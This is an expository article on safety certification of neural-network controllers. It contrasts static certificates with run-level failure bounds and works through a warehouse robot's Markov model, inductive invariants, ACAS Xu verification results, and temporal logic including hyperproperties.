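# Certifying a fixed system and bounding the risk of its runs

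## Configurations, runs and two kinds of guarantee

In safety engineering, certification means showing with evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, usually before it is used. The requirement can concern the system as it stands, for example that braking software responds to every obstacle signal. It can also concern what happens while the system operates, for example that the chance of a failed stop in a year of service is below some figure. People often call these guarantees "static" and "dynamic". The labels are convenient but rather misleading, because they cover four separate distinctions that need not coincide.

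In the 1980s, computer scientists found algorithms that compute the probability that a program with random steps satisfies a statement in temporal logic, a notation for describing behaviour over time (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). Their main purpose was to verify that randomised algorithms were correct. Researchers then developed logics for stating bounds on such probabilities, and in recent years they have shifted their attention from checking a fixed model to constructing a controller that meets its specification from the outset. Technical standards for safety-critical equipment also use "safety integrity levels", which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. "Runtime verification", the checking of a program as it executes, got its name from a workshop in 2001.

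### A robot and its shift

One example is a robot that carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. Its controller is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The controller makes 1,000 decisions in a shift. For each one, it receives sensor readings and picks an action, such as carrying on, slowing down or turning.

The robot's *configuration* is everything that stays fixed when someone certifies it: the code, the network's weights (the numbers set by training), settings such as the top speed, the tools it can operate, and its permissions, such as which aisles it may enter. Settings are included because a poor choice of them can make the system fail. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless car with three simple parts: a planner that drew its path, a safety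 system that braked when the car strayed too far from the path and too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray, the safety system slowed it, the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An analysis found no inherent flaw in the software design; the problem came from a poor choice of parameters for the planned paths.

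The *environment* is everything outside the configuration that interacts with it, including the floor, shelves, people and forklift trucks. The robot and its environment form a *closed loop* because the controller's actions help to produce its later inputs. For example, when the robot slows, a person in front of it might step across, which changes the scanner reading that the controller receives next.

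A *run* is one execution of the system in its environment, here one shift, written as the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s₁₀₀₀. Other writers call it an execution, trace or trajectory. A *prefix* is the part of a run that has already happened, for example the first 600 decisions. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which a guarantee is meant to hold. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it has observed so far.

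*Closing the Loop* (2026) formally defines a neural network in a closed loop using eleven entries, only one of which is the network itself. The others include the possible initial states, the law of motion, the disturbances the system has to tolerate, the length of a time step, the horizon T, and the states that count as unsafe at each step up to T. Changing any of these changes the safety question, even if the network stays the same.

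### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

Defining the probability of a collision requires an *environment model*, an assumed law for how the environment responds to actions. With the policy built in, the simplest useful model of the closed loop is a *Markov chain*. It has a set of states, a starting state, and for each state s a probability P(s′ | s) of moving to each state s′ at the next step. The defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

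Three states are enough to model the robot: *clear* (nobody is within two metres), *near* (somebody is) and *collision* (the robot has hit a person). The figures here are invented. At each decision, the chain moves from *clear* to *near* with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays in *clear*. It moves from *near* to *collision* with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns to *clear*. A collision ends the shift, so the chain never leaves that state.

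Write R(k, s) for the probability of a collision within k more decisions, starting from state s. It equals 1 if s is *collision*. With no decisions left it equals 0 in the other two states. For everything else one works backwards:

R(k, s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · R(k − 1, s′), summing over all next states s′.

A thousand rounds of this arithmetic, starting from *clear*, give a risk of about 0.98% per shift.

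A *Markov decision process* adds choice. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it by a set of states with an initial state, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when an available action a is taken in state s. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states that specifications mention. Their example is a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell it can head east or southeast, and heading east succeeds with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. The process does not specify which direction the robot picks. Until that is specified, the robot's chance of entering the hazard cell has only a highest and a lowest value.

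A policy π specifies the missing choice of action. In their definition, it may depend on the whole path so far and may pick actions at random. With the policy fixed, the system's behaviour is fully probabilistic. If the policy assigns one action to each state, the result is a Markov chain on the same states, with P(s′ | s) = T(s′ | s, π(s)). A policy with memory also gives a Markov chain, but its states must include the memory. In the warehouse example, suppose the robot can either slow down in *near*, with the collision probability of 0.001 used above, or carry on, with a probability of 0.01. The probability of a collision per shift is then 0.98% if the robot always slows down and about 9.4% if it always carries on.

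The state has to contain enough information for the Markov assumption to be true. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) models an aircraft collision-avoidance system as a decision process and includes the previous advisory to the aircraft in the state, since the aircraft's next movement depends on it. A robot whose brakes wear noticeably during a shift would need brake wear in its state.

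### Two claims about the same robot

Here are the two kinds of guarantee side by side.

- This controller has property P: whenever the scanner reports a person within two metres, its output is "slow down".
- The probability of a collision within 1,000 decisions is at most 1%.

In symbols, P means that N(x) = slow for every input x that reports a person near, where N is the network. The claim about the shift is written P≤0.01 [F≤1000 collision] in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' notation. The P in front now stands for probability, and F≤1000 means "at some point within 1,000 steps". They make a claim of the same form about their grid robot, P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal], which means that the robot reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever policy it follows. Freedom from collisions is a safety property, whereas "every parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property.

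Neither claim about the warehouse robot implies the other. If the warehouse gets busier, so that somebody comes near with probability 0.02 per decision instead of 0.01, the network's weights don't change and P still holds, but the probability of a collision in a shift rises to about 1.9%. Conversely, a controller that sometimes fails to slow down when it should doesn't satisfy P, but its probability of a collision in a shift could still be well under 1% in a building where people seldom walk.

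### Four differences behind "static" and "dynamic"

A claim can be about a component or the closed loop. P is about the controller, whereas the 1% bound is about the controller in its warehouse. This distinction matters for ACAS Xu, a system under development that issues turn advisories to help unmanned aircraft avoid other traffic. Because its rule table was so large, researchers compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into a set of neural networks, which became a common test case for verification methods. Most of that work checked single executions of a network for properties such as "if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the output is a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. Even assuming perfect sensors, advisories followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight, their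 search found collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Engineers normally guard against this by breaking the requirement on the whole system down into requirements on each part. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) argues that this fails for a neural network because nobody can refine the system's requirements to the level of the network, and even with a full specification, training does not guarantee a network that meets it. The evidence therefore has to concern the whole system.

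A claim can also be about single states and steps, or about whole runs. P applies to one input at a time. A claim about runs either covers all of them ("no run contains a collision") or gives an upper bound on the probability of a bad one. Claims about all runs are stronger, but they are often false for uninformative reasons. Katz and colleagues point out that if a model allows both aircraft a realistic range of accelerations, some sequence of them will probably end in a collision, and a yes-or-no analysis then marks the system unsafe however unlikely that sequence is.

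Whether a guarantee covers one step or a whole run is a separate question from whether it covers a component or the closed loop, although the usual examples pair the two distinctions. "No single decision leads straight from *clear* to *collision*" is a claim about one step of the closed loop, and it is true in the three-state chain. "The controller never orders four reversals in a row, whatever the scanner reports" covers whole sequences of decisions but concerns the controller alone. Getting from guarantees about single steps to guarantees about runs is harder than it looks. For AI agents that do security work in stages, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports that with three or more steps, even full knowledge of how each pair of steps fails together does not determine the risk of the run.

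Guarantees also differ in whether the evidence is gathered before the run or during it. The word "dynamic" is most misleading here, because a bound on runs can be complete before any run begins. Katz and colleagues took collision-avoidance networks loosely modelled on the ACAS X family, divided the possible inputs into small cells, and used a verification tool to find every advisory that a network could give within each cell. They then worked backwards with a recursion like the one above, always assuming the worst advisory and the worst outcome that a cell allowed. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with one advisory per second, the probability of a near mid-air collision was below 0.0605 from every starting state in the model. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and required no flights. The bound holds relative to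 the model, which assumes, for example, that an aircraft told to manoeuvre accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

Evidence gathered during the run takes the prefix into account. If the robot reaches decision 600 without a collision and the floor is clear, the risk of a collision in the remaining 400 decisions is 0.39% under the three-state chain. If somebody has just come near, it is 0.49%. Nobody could have known at the start of the shift which figure would apply. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) applies a similar idea in its "dynamic safety cases", which add runtime monitors to the traditional assurance case, a structured argument for a system's safety that engineers write before deployment and that can go out of date in operation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) combines the two sources of evidence. It uses a failure bound established in advance as the baseline for an onboard monitor,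 which can trigger a fallback manoeuvre when conditions move outside the range that the certificate covers.

Finally, the configuration may be frozen or free to change. The certificate proposed in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) carries a signature tied to a hash of the code (a short fingerprint of its exact text), the model version, and the version of the ontology, the formal vocabulary of the agent's field of work. Any change to these voids the certificate. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses "dynamic" in yet another sense, for certification that continues as the system, its use and its context change. A robot that adjusts its own weights during the shift falls somewhere between frozen and free to change. One can still define the risk of its run, but its weights are now part of the state rather than the configuration, and the rule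 by which it learns stays fixed. The recursion is the same in principle, but the number of states becomes enormous.

The labels "static" and "dynamic" fit the bound for the collision-avoidance networks poorly, because both apply. The bound is dynamic in that it covers the closed loop and whole runs, but it is also static in that it was established in advance for frozen networks. Two other terms are more exact, and one result can meet both definitions. A *static certificate* is a claim about a fixed configuration, established before it runs. A *run-level bound* is an upper limit on the probability that a run contains any failure within its horizon.

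### Risk and confidence

When a tester estimates the robot's risk by counting collisions instead of calculating it from a model, the result also needs a confidence level, which is easy to mistake for the risk. Suppose the robot completes 300 test shifts without a collision, the shifts are independent, and conditions stay the same. If the true risk were above 1% per shift, the probability of 300 shifts without a collision would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1% per shift.

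The 1% bound means that, in the long run, at most one shift in a hundred contains a collision. The 95% confidence describes the test's reliability. If a robot's risk is above 1%, a tester who always follows this procedure will wrongly pass it less than one time in twenty. Another 159 clean shifts would raise the confidence to 99%, but the robot's actual risk would stay the same.

The notation is also confusing because δ means different things in different papers. In *Bounding the Black Box*, δ is the bound on failure, for example 10⁻⁹, and the confidence level is 1 − α = 0.99. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) samples runs of a learned policy to limit how far it violates its safety constraints. It uses ε for the violation level and δ for the confidence.

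A bound that comes from calculation alone, like the 0.0605 for the aircraft, needs no confidence level. Its uncertainty lies in the environment model because, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress, such a proof applies to the model and not the actual system. If people come near the warehouse robot twice as often as its model assumes, the proof that the risk is at most 1% remains valid for the model, but the actual risk is 1.9%.

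## What certifying a fixed configuration establishes

To make a static certificate, the certifier fixes the configuration, writes down the requirement, states the operating conditions, produces evidence that the configuration meets the requirement in those conditions, and signs the result. For the warehouse robot, the requirement could be property P ("slow down" whenever the scanner reports a person within two metres), and the operating conditions would include the range of readings the scanner can produce. The evidence can be a proof, or test results that support a statistical claim.

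Writing down the requirement can be hard. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One rule advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a driverless car may be unable to pass it without breaking one of the rules. No software could then satisfy a specification that contains both rules and requires the car to pass.

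Once everything is fixed, either every allowed behaviour meets the requirement or there is a counterexample, a specific input or run that violates it. A verification tool often runs out of time before it determines which.

### A proof for runs of any length

A static certificate can cover runs of unlimited length. The standard way to get one is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds in every starting state and that every possible step preserves.

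In a simplified example, a robot drives towards a wall. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in whole metres and v is the speed, which can be 0, 1 or 2 metres per step. If d is at least 3, the controller raises the speed by 1, up to a maximum of 2. Otherwise it lowers the speed by 1, down to a minimum of 0. The robot then moves forward at the new speed. It starts at rest, at any distance. A negative d means the robot has hit the wall, so d must be at least 0 at all times.

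From ten metres away the run is (10, 0), (9, 1), (7, 2), (5, 2), (3, 2), (1, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0). The robot stops just in time, but that is only one run. To cover them all, the obvious candidate for an invariant is the requirement itself, d ≥ 0. This doesn't work. The state (0, 2) satisfies d ≥ 0, and the next step from there leads to (−1, 1). No run ever reaches (0, 2), but nothing in the condition rules it out. A slightly stronger condition does:

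I: d ≥ 0, and if v = 2 then d ≥ 1.

There are four things to check.

- At the start v = 0 and d ≥ 0, so I holds.
- If d ≥ 3, the new speed is at most 2, so the new distance is at least 1 and I still holds.
- If d ≤ 2 and v = 2, the speed drops to 1. I guarantees that d was at least 1, so the new distance is at least 0.
- If d ≤ 2 and v ≤ 1, the speed drops to 0 and the robot stays where it is.

So I holds in every state of every run, and I implies d ≥ 0. The argument does not use the number of steps or the starting distance.

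The three-state chain for the warehouse has no such proof. It can go from *clear* to *near* and from *near* to *collision*, so any condition that holds in *clear* and still holds after every step must also hold in *collision*. The best available claim is a probability over a stated horizon, because the chain's risk rises from 0.98% over one shift to about 63% over a hundred shifts.

### Verifying a neural network

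The braking rule has two cases, so a person can check it by hand. Verifying a neural network N usually means checking whether N(x) lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs for every input x in a region X. Property P has this form.

Many networks consist of units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of earlier values. Each unit is either inactive, with output 0, or active, with output z. For any one pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying a property of such a network is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. There is still an algorithm that always finishes with an answer, whereas Rice's theorem rules that out for programs in general.

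A small example shows how current tools avoid checking most of the patterns. Let N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose the claim is that N(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. A tool first computes a range for each unit. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it allows for both units equaling 1 at once, which can't happen. The tool therefore splits the inputs at 0. When x ≥ 0 the second unit is 0, and when x ≤ 0 the first unit is 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim. The leading tools propagate tighter bounds than these through much larger networks, and split only where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the claim holds.

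In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools did on 3,373 such questions in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

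A network's size alone doesn't determine what these tools can prove. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. It proved 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers (image networks with the architecture that language models use), cut down to about 70,000 parameters each. Most of the image properties concern small changes to one picture at a time, so a proof covers a tiny part of the images a camera might capture. The only language networks in the competition were small classifiers that receive 30 numbers summarising a sentence. The best tools proved 418 of those 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. These proofs don't cover the language model that turns the sentence into numbers.

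The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. Anybody can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. For the vision transformers, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties. It may be better at this architecture, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The people who designed these questions had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. The scoring may not expose them either, because a false proof loses points only if somebody produces a valid counterexample.

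### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The best-studied test case for these methods is the set of networks that compress the ACAS Xu rule table. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no action needed), and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

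In 2017 Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with their tool Reluplex. Their results were as follows.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
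| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Both hold for all 42 |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Holds |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails |
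| 6, 9 and 10. Advisories are consistent in three other regions | 1 each | All hold |

The proofs of property 1 alone took more than four days of computing. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the standard set, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

A network can fail a property because the requirement is too strict, even if the network has no fault. *Reluplex* reports that the failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, exposed a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers intended to retrain the network. A single counterexample also doesn't indicate how common a failure is. For one of the networks, *The #DNN-Verification Problem*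 (2023) derives a guaranteed lower bound of 2.35% on the share of inputs covered by property 2 that violate it.

### From advisories to collisions

None of the ten properties is about collisions, which depend on a long sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards from collisions. They defined a collision as any state in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

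The networks' inputs were rounded to a grid to keep the search finite. Whenever the search found a collision, it was replayed on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, the grid was made finer.

The collisions that remained after this test have various causes. In one, a network issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, which takes 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to +180 degrees, so the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other even though the intruder has hardly moved. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the root cause.

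They then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. When they restricted the speed of the system's own aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs never collides. The search stopped because no earlier states were left, so this proof, like the one for the braking robot, covers runs of any length. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

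For comparison, Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude. On average, about 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision, or one in 88,000. The encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles, so this rate is not the risk in real traffic. The verdict would be "unsafe" whether collisions were this rare or occurred in a third of encounters.

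Other closed-loop proofs avoid following the system through time. One group of questions in the 2026 competition combines the controller, the law of motion and a candidate invariant into a single network. Whether every step preserves the invariant then becomes a question about the network's inputs and outputs, which ordinary tools can answer. Three tools answered all 12 questions, with six candidates passing and six failing. The systems had only two to six state variables. Similar questions about the stability of a quadrotor drone's controller led to 68 proofs. The law of motion in those questions was a network trained to approximate the drone's dynamics, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

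*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work differently. A proof about the aircraft's motion first establishes which advisories keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, and a verification tool then checks that the network outputs only those advisories. This avoids having to analyse the network and the motion together. The main test case is a system that issues vertical advisories. The approach requires someone to work out the safe advisories beforehand, which earlier researchers had done for this kind of system.

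### Strengths and conditions

A static proof's main strength is that it covers every allowed input, including those that testing would almost never reach. In encounters where the aircraft were also closing vertically, Bak and Tran's simulations averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs. A tester who ran 1.5 million simulations would most likely have seen no collisions and might have concluded that the system was safe.

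Outsiders who have the weights, the property and the tool can also audit the result by repeating the whole analysis. They still have to trust the tool, so Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. A static proof also adds no computation during the run, since the 32 minutes of computing for fast aircraft happened once, on the ground.

The certification holds only within the operating domain. The proof for speeds of 1,000 feet per second and above doesn't cover an aircraft flying at 964, and it doesn't prevent anyone from flying at that speed. Some other part of the system, or the operator, has to keep the aircraft within the range.

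It also depends on the assumptions about sensors and motion. Bak and Tran deliberately assumed ideal conditions, because a collision under those conditions is convincing evidence that the system is flawed. The same assumptions weaken a proof of safety, since a noisy sensor or a slow pilot could cause a collision that the proof for fast aircraft doesn't cover. Their analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could in principle cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The proof for the braking robot also relies on ideal conditions. If one braking command fails on a wet floor when the robot is in state (1, 2), the robot hits the wall even though the proof contains no error.

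Finally, the configuration has to stay exactly as it was when it was certified, including details that are easy to overlook. The proof for fast aircraft applies to networks with rounded inputs, so an operator who relies on it has to round the inputs in the same way. Many verification methods treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every operation. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one version of the software that runs the networks, because a counterexample close to the boundary can be valid on one setup and invalid on another. Retraining is a much larger change. Correcting the network that failed property 8 would give it new weights, and somebody would have to prove its other properties again.

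## What statements about whole runs can express

The proof for the braking robot covers every run, but we can check the requirement it establishes, d ≥ 0, from each state alone. Other requirements depend on history. For example, if a robot must receive clearance before it enters the loading bay, seeing it there isn't enough to tell whether it broke the rule.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) use a definition that covers both sorts of requirement. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends. A *property* is the set of runs that count as acceptable, and a system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. For instance, "no collisions" is the set of all sequences in which *collision* never appears.

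### Safety and liveness

A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix with no continuation in P. "No collisions" is a safety property because no continuation can undo a collision. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation in P. "Every parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property because a parcel that is ten hours late may still arrive.

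Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the robot has to stay out of aisle 4 until a supervisor unlocks it, and the supervisor has to unlock it at some point. Entering too early is irreparable, but after any finite wait the supervisor can still unlock the aisle. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part consists of all runs in which every prefix has a continuation in P. It contains P and any extra runs that never go irreparably wrong but aren't in P. In the example, the extra runs are those in which the robot waits forever and the supervisor never unlocks the aisle. The liveness part consists of all runs except the extra ones.

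The liveness part really is a liveness property, because every prefix has a continuation in it. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in the liveness part. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside the safety part, so none of them is an extra run and all of them are in the liveness part.

An inductive invariant is enough to prove the safety part. To prove the liveness part, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever. The braking robot also has to come to a final stop, and 2d + v is such a quantity for proving that it does. It falls by at least 1 at every step until the final stop, and the invariant I keeps it from going below 0. In the run from ten metres, it takes the values 20, 19, 16, 12, 8, 4, 1 and 0.

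Any requirement that depends only on the first T steps of a run is a safety property, so fixing a horizon T removes the need for liveness properties. For example, "every parcel arrives within 1,000 decisions" is a safety property because once 1,000 decisions have passed with a parcel still on board, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Someone has to choose T, though, and with T set to 1,000, a parcel that arrives at decision 1,001 counts as a failure.

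### Order, deadlines and repetition

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977, is a compact notation for properties of runs. Its formulas start from statements about a single state, such as *rest* (the robot is standing still), and combine them with ¬ (not), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and four temporal operators:

- X φ: φ holds at the next state.
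- F φ: φ holds now or at some later state.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later state.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every state before that.

Here are three requirements on the warehouse robot.

- **Order.** The robot stays out of the loading bay until it has clearance: ¬bay U clear.
- **Deadline.** Whenever somebody presses the stop button, the robot is at rest within three steps: G (stop → F≤3 rest). F≤3 rest is short for rest ∨ X rest ∨ XX rest ∨ XXX rest.
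- **Repetition.** The robot keeps returning to the charger: G F charger.

The deadline formula is a safety property and the repetition formula is a liveness property. The order formula combines both, because U requires the clearance to come at some point. If a shift without any clearance is acceptable, the right formula is (¬bay U clear) ∨ G ¬bay, which is a safety property. Someone translating the rule from English could easily miss the difference.

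Signal temporal logic is a notation related to LTL, but it uses intervals of time instead of counting steps. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to describe a delivery robot's task. The robot has to keep out of regions C and D from time 0 to time 3, reach region A between times 1 and 2, and reach region B at most one time unit after A. One formula covers avoidance, order and deadlines. No condition on single positions could express it, because whether a visit to B counts depends on when the robot was in A.

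### Adding probability

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) extends this kind of notation to systems with random steps. The 1% bound on collisions in a shift is one of its formulas. The general form is

P≤ε [F≤T unsafe],

and it is easiest to read from the inside. *Unsafe* is true or false of a state. F≤T unsafe is true or false of a run. The whole formula is again true or false of a state: take all the runs that start there, add up the probabilities of those that reach an unsafe state in time, and compare the total with ε.

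In the three-state warehouse chain, with ε = 1% and T = 1,000, the formula is true in *clear*, where the risk is 0.98%. It is false in *near*, where the risk is about 1.08% because the robot starts the shift with somebody close by.

Since the whole formula describes a state, it can be part of another formula. For example, P≥0.99 [G≤1000 P≤0.002 [F≤10 collision]] means that, with probability at least 99%, the robot spends the entire shift in states where the risk of a collision over the next ten decisions is at most 0.2%. This requirement limits how often the robot gets into dangerous situations, including those that don't end in a collision.

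A failure probability counts a run that barely succeeds the same as one that succeeds comfortably. Lindemann and colleagues draw six paths for their delivery robot, of which one violates the formula and five satisfy it, one of them only by a small margin. They therefore define a run's margin as the largest disturbance it could absorb without violating the formula, and apply measures of tail risk to it, such as the average margin over the worst few per cent of runs. They used these measures in a driving simulator to select the least risky of four neural networks that keep a car in its lane.

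### Claims about all runs together

The claim that the risk is at most 1% is about the distribution, that is, how probability is spread over the runs. A single shift can't prove or refute it, whether or not there is a collision. The same runs are possible in the original warehouse and the busy one, where somebody comes close twice as often, but the claim is true only in the original. So no set of acceptable runs can represent the claim.

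Other requirements also cannot be checked one run at a time. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a service whose mean response time must not exceed one second. This is an ordinary property if the limit applies to each run separately, but not if it applies to the mean over all runs, because whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are. They call this more general kind of requirement a *hyperproperty*. A property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, each describing one acceptable system.

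Whether the 1% bound is a hyperproperty depends on how the system is described. If states don't record probabilities, it isn't one, because the two warehouses have the same set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider fit probabilistic systems into their framework by adding information to the states. If each state also records the probability of the step that led to it, the two warehouses have different sets of runs, and the bound becomes a hyperproperty. Someone who has the model can then refute the bound for the busy warehouse by listing runs with collisions until their probabilities total more than 1%. A tester who only watches the robot doesn't see these probabilities and can't strictly refute the bound from any finite number of shifts.

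A system keeps an ordinary property when some of its runs are removed, but it can lose a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret, but without the first two options the program always reveals it. A bound on average risk can fail in a similar way. An operator who uses the robot only on the busiest days removes the quiet shifts, so the average risk per shift rises.

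Some hyperproperties do reduce to ordinary safety. Suppose the scanner also reads staff badges, and the robot's actions must not depend on whose badge it reads. Showing a violation takes two runs whose readings differ only in the badges but whose actions differ. A verifier can run two copies of the controller side by side on such pairs of readings and look for an invariant under which their actions always agree. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if k runs are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is equivalent to a safety property of k copies of the system. Standard temporal logics can refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) adds explicit references to several.

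### Reducing a run-level bound to a static claim

All this may suggest that run-level bounds and static certificates differ in kind. There is a good argument that they don't.

The first step is to add memory. Under the deadline requirement, the robot must be at rest within three steps of somebody pressing the stop button. Checking this takes only a little knowledge of the past. An *automaton*, a simple machine that reads the run state by state, can keep this record in a memory m with five possible values: *none*, 0, 1, 2 and *fail*. The memory m starts at *none* and follows these rules.

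- If the robot is at rest, m becomes *none*.
- If the robot is moving, m is *none* and somebody presses the button, m becomes 0.
- If the robot is moving and m is 0 or 1, m goes up by 1.
- If the robot is moving and m is 2, m becomes *fail* and stays there, whatever happens next.

Otherwise m stays as it is. The pair (s, m) can now be treated as the state of a larger system. A run meets the deadline requirement exactly when m never becomes *fail*, which is a condition on single states, so the certifier can look for an inductive invariant that implies it, as for the braking robot. The safety version of the loading-bay rule works the same way, with a memory that records whether clearance has come and whether the robot went in too early.

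If the robot and its warehouse form a Markov chain, so do the pairs (s, m). A fixed controller, environment model, starting state and horizon T together determine the probability of every run of T steps. The total probability of the runs in which m becomes *fail* is r, and the run-level bound is the inequality r ≤ ε.

This inequality is already true or false before the robot moves. It is a static claim, like property P, which requires the network to output "slow down" whenever somebody is near, but it covers the controller, the environment model, the starting state and the horizon together rather than just the network.

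### Four replies

One reply is that nobody knows the law by which the environment responds. The certifier can instead use a set of possible laws. If the probability that somebody comes near may lie anywhere between 0.005 and 0.02, and may vary during the shift, the highest possible risk is still about 1.9%. "The risk is at most 2% under every law in the set" is again a static claim. Clarkson and Schneider mention a more extreme version, in which the model omits unknown probabilities and lists only what can happen. That would be useless in the warehouse, because a collision can happen. The set therefore has to be narrow enough to give a useful bound and wide enough to include the actual warehouse, and no calculation on the model can show that it is wide enough. Lindemann and colleagues point out that failures often come from modelling errors and from shifts in the conditions that generate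 the data. This reply leaves the reduction intact, but it shows that the larger object includes the environment's law, which the certifier neither builds nor controls.

The certifier can also answer the objection that a useful bound should take account of what has happened so far. The figures of 0.39% and 0.49% for the last 400 decisions of a shift do this, and both follow from the model. Before the shift, the certifier can compute such figures for every state and every number of remaining decisions, so during the shift one only has to look up the right entry in a table. The figures are also consistent with the original 0.98%, since a collision occurs in the first 600 decisions with probability 0.59%, and the rest add about 0.39%. If the robot changes its behaviour according to the table, the table becomes part of the policy, and the reduction applies to the new policy.

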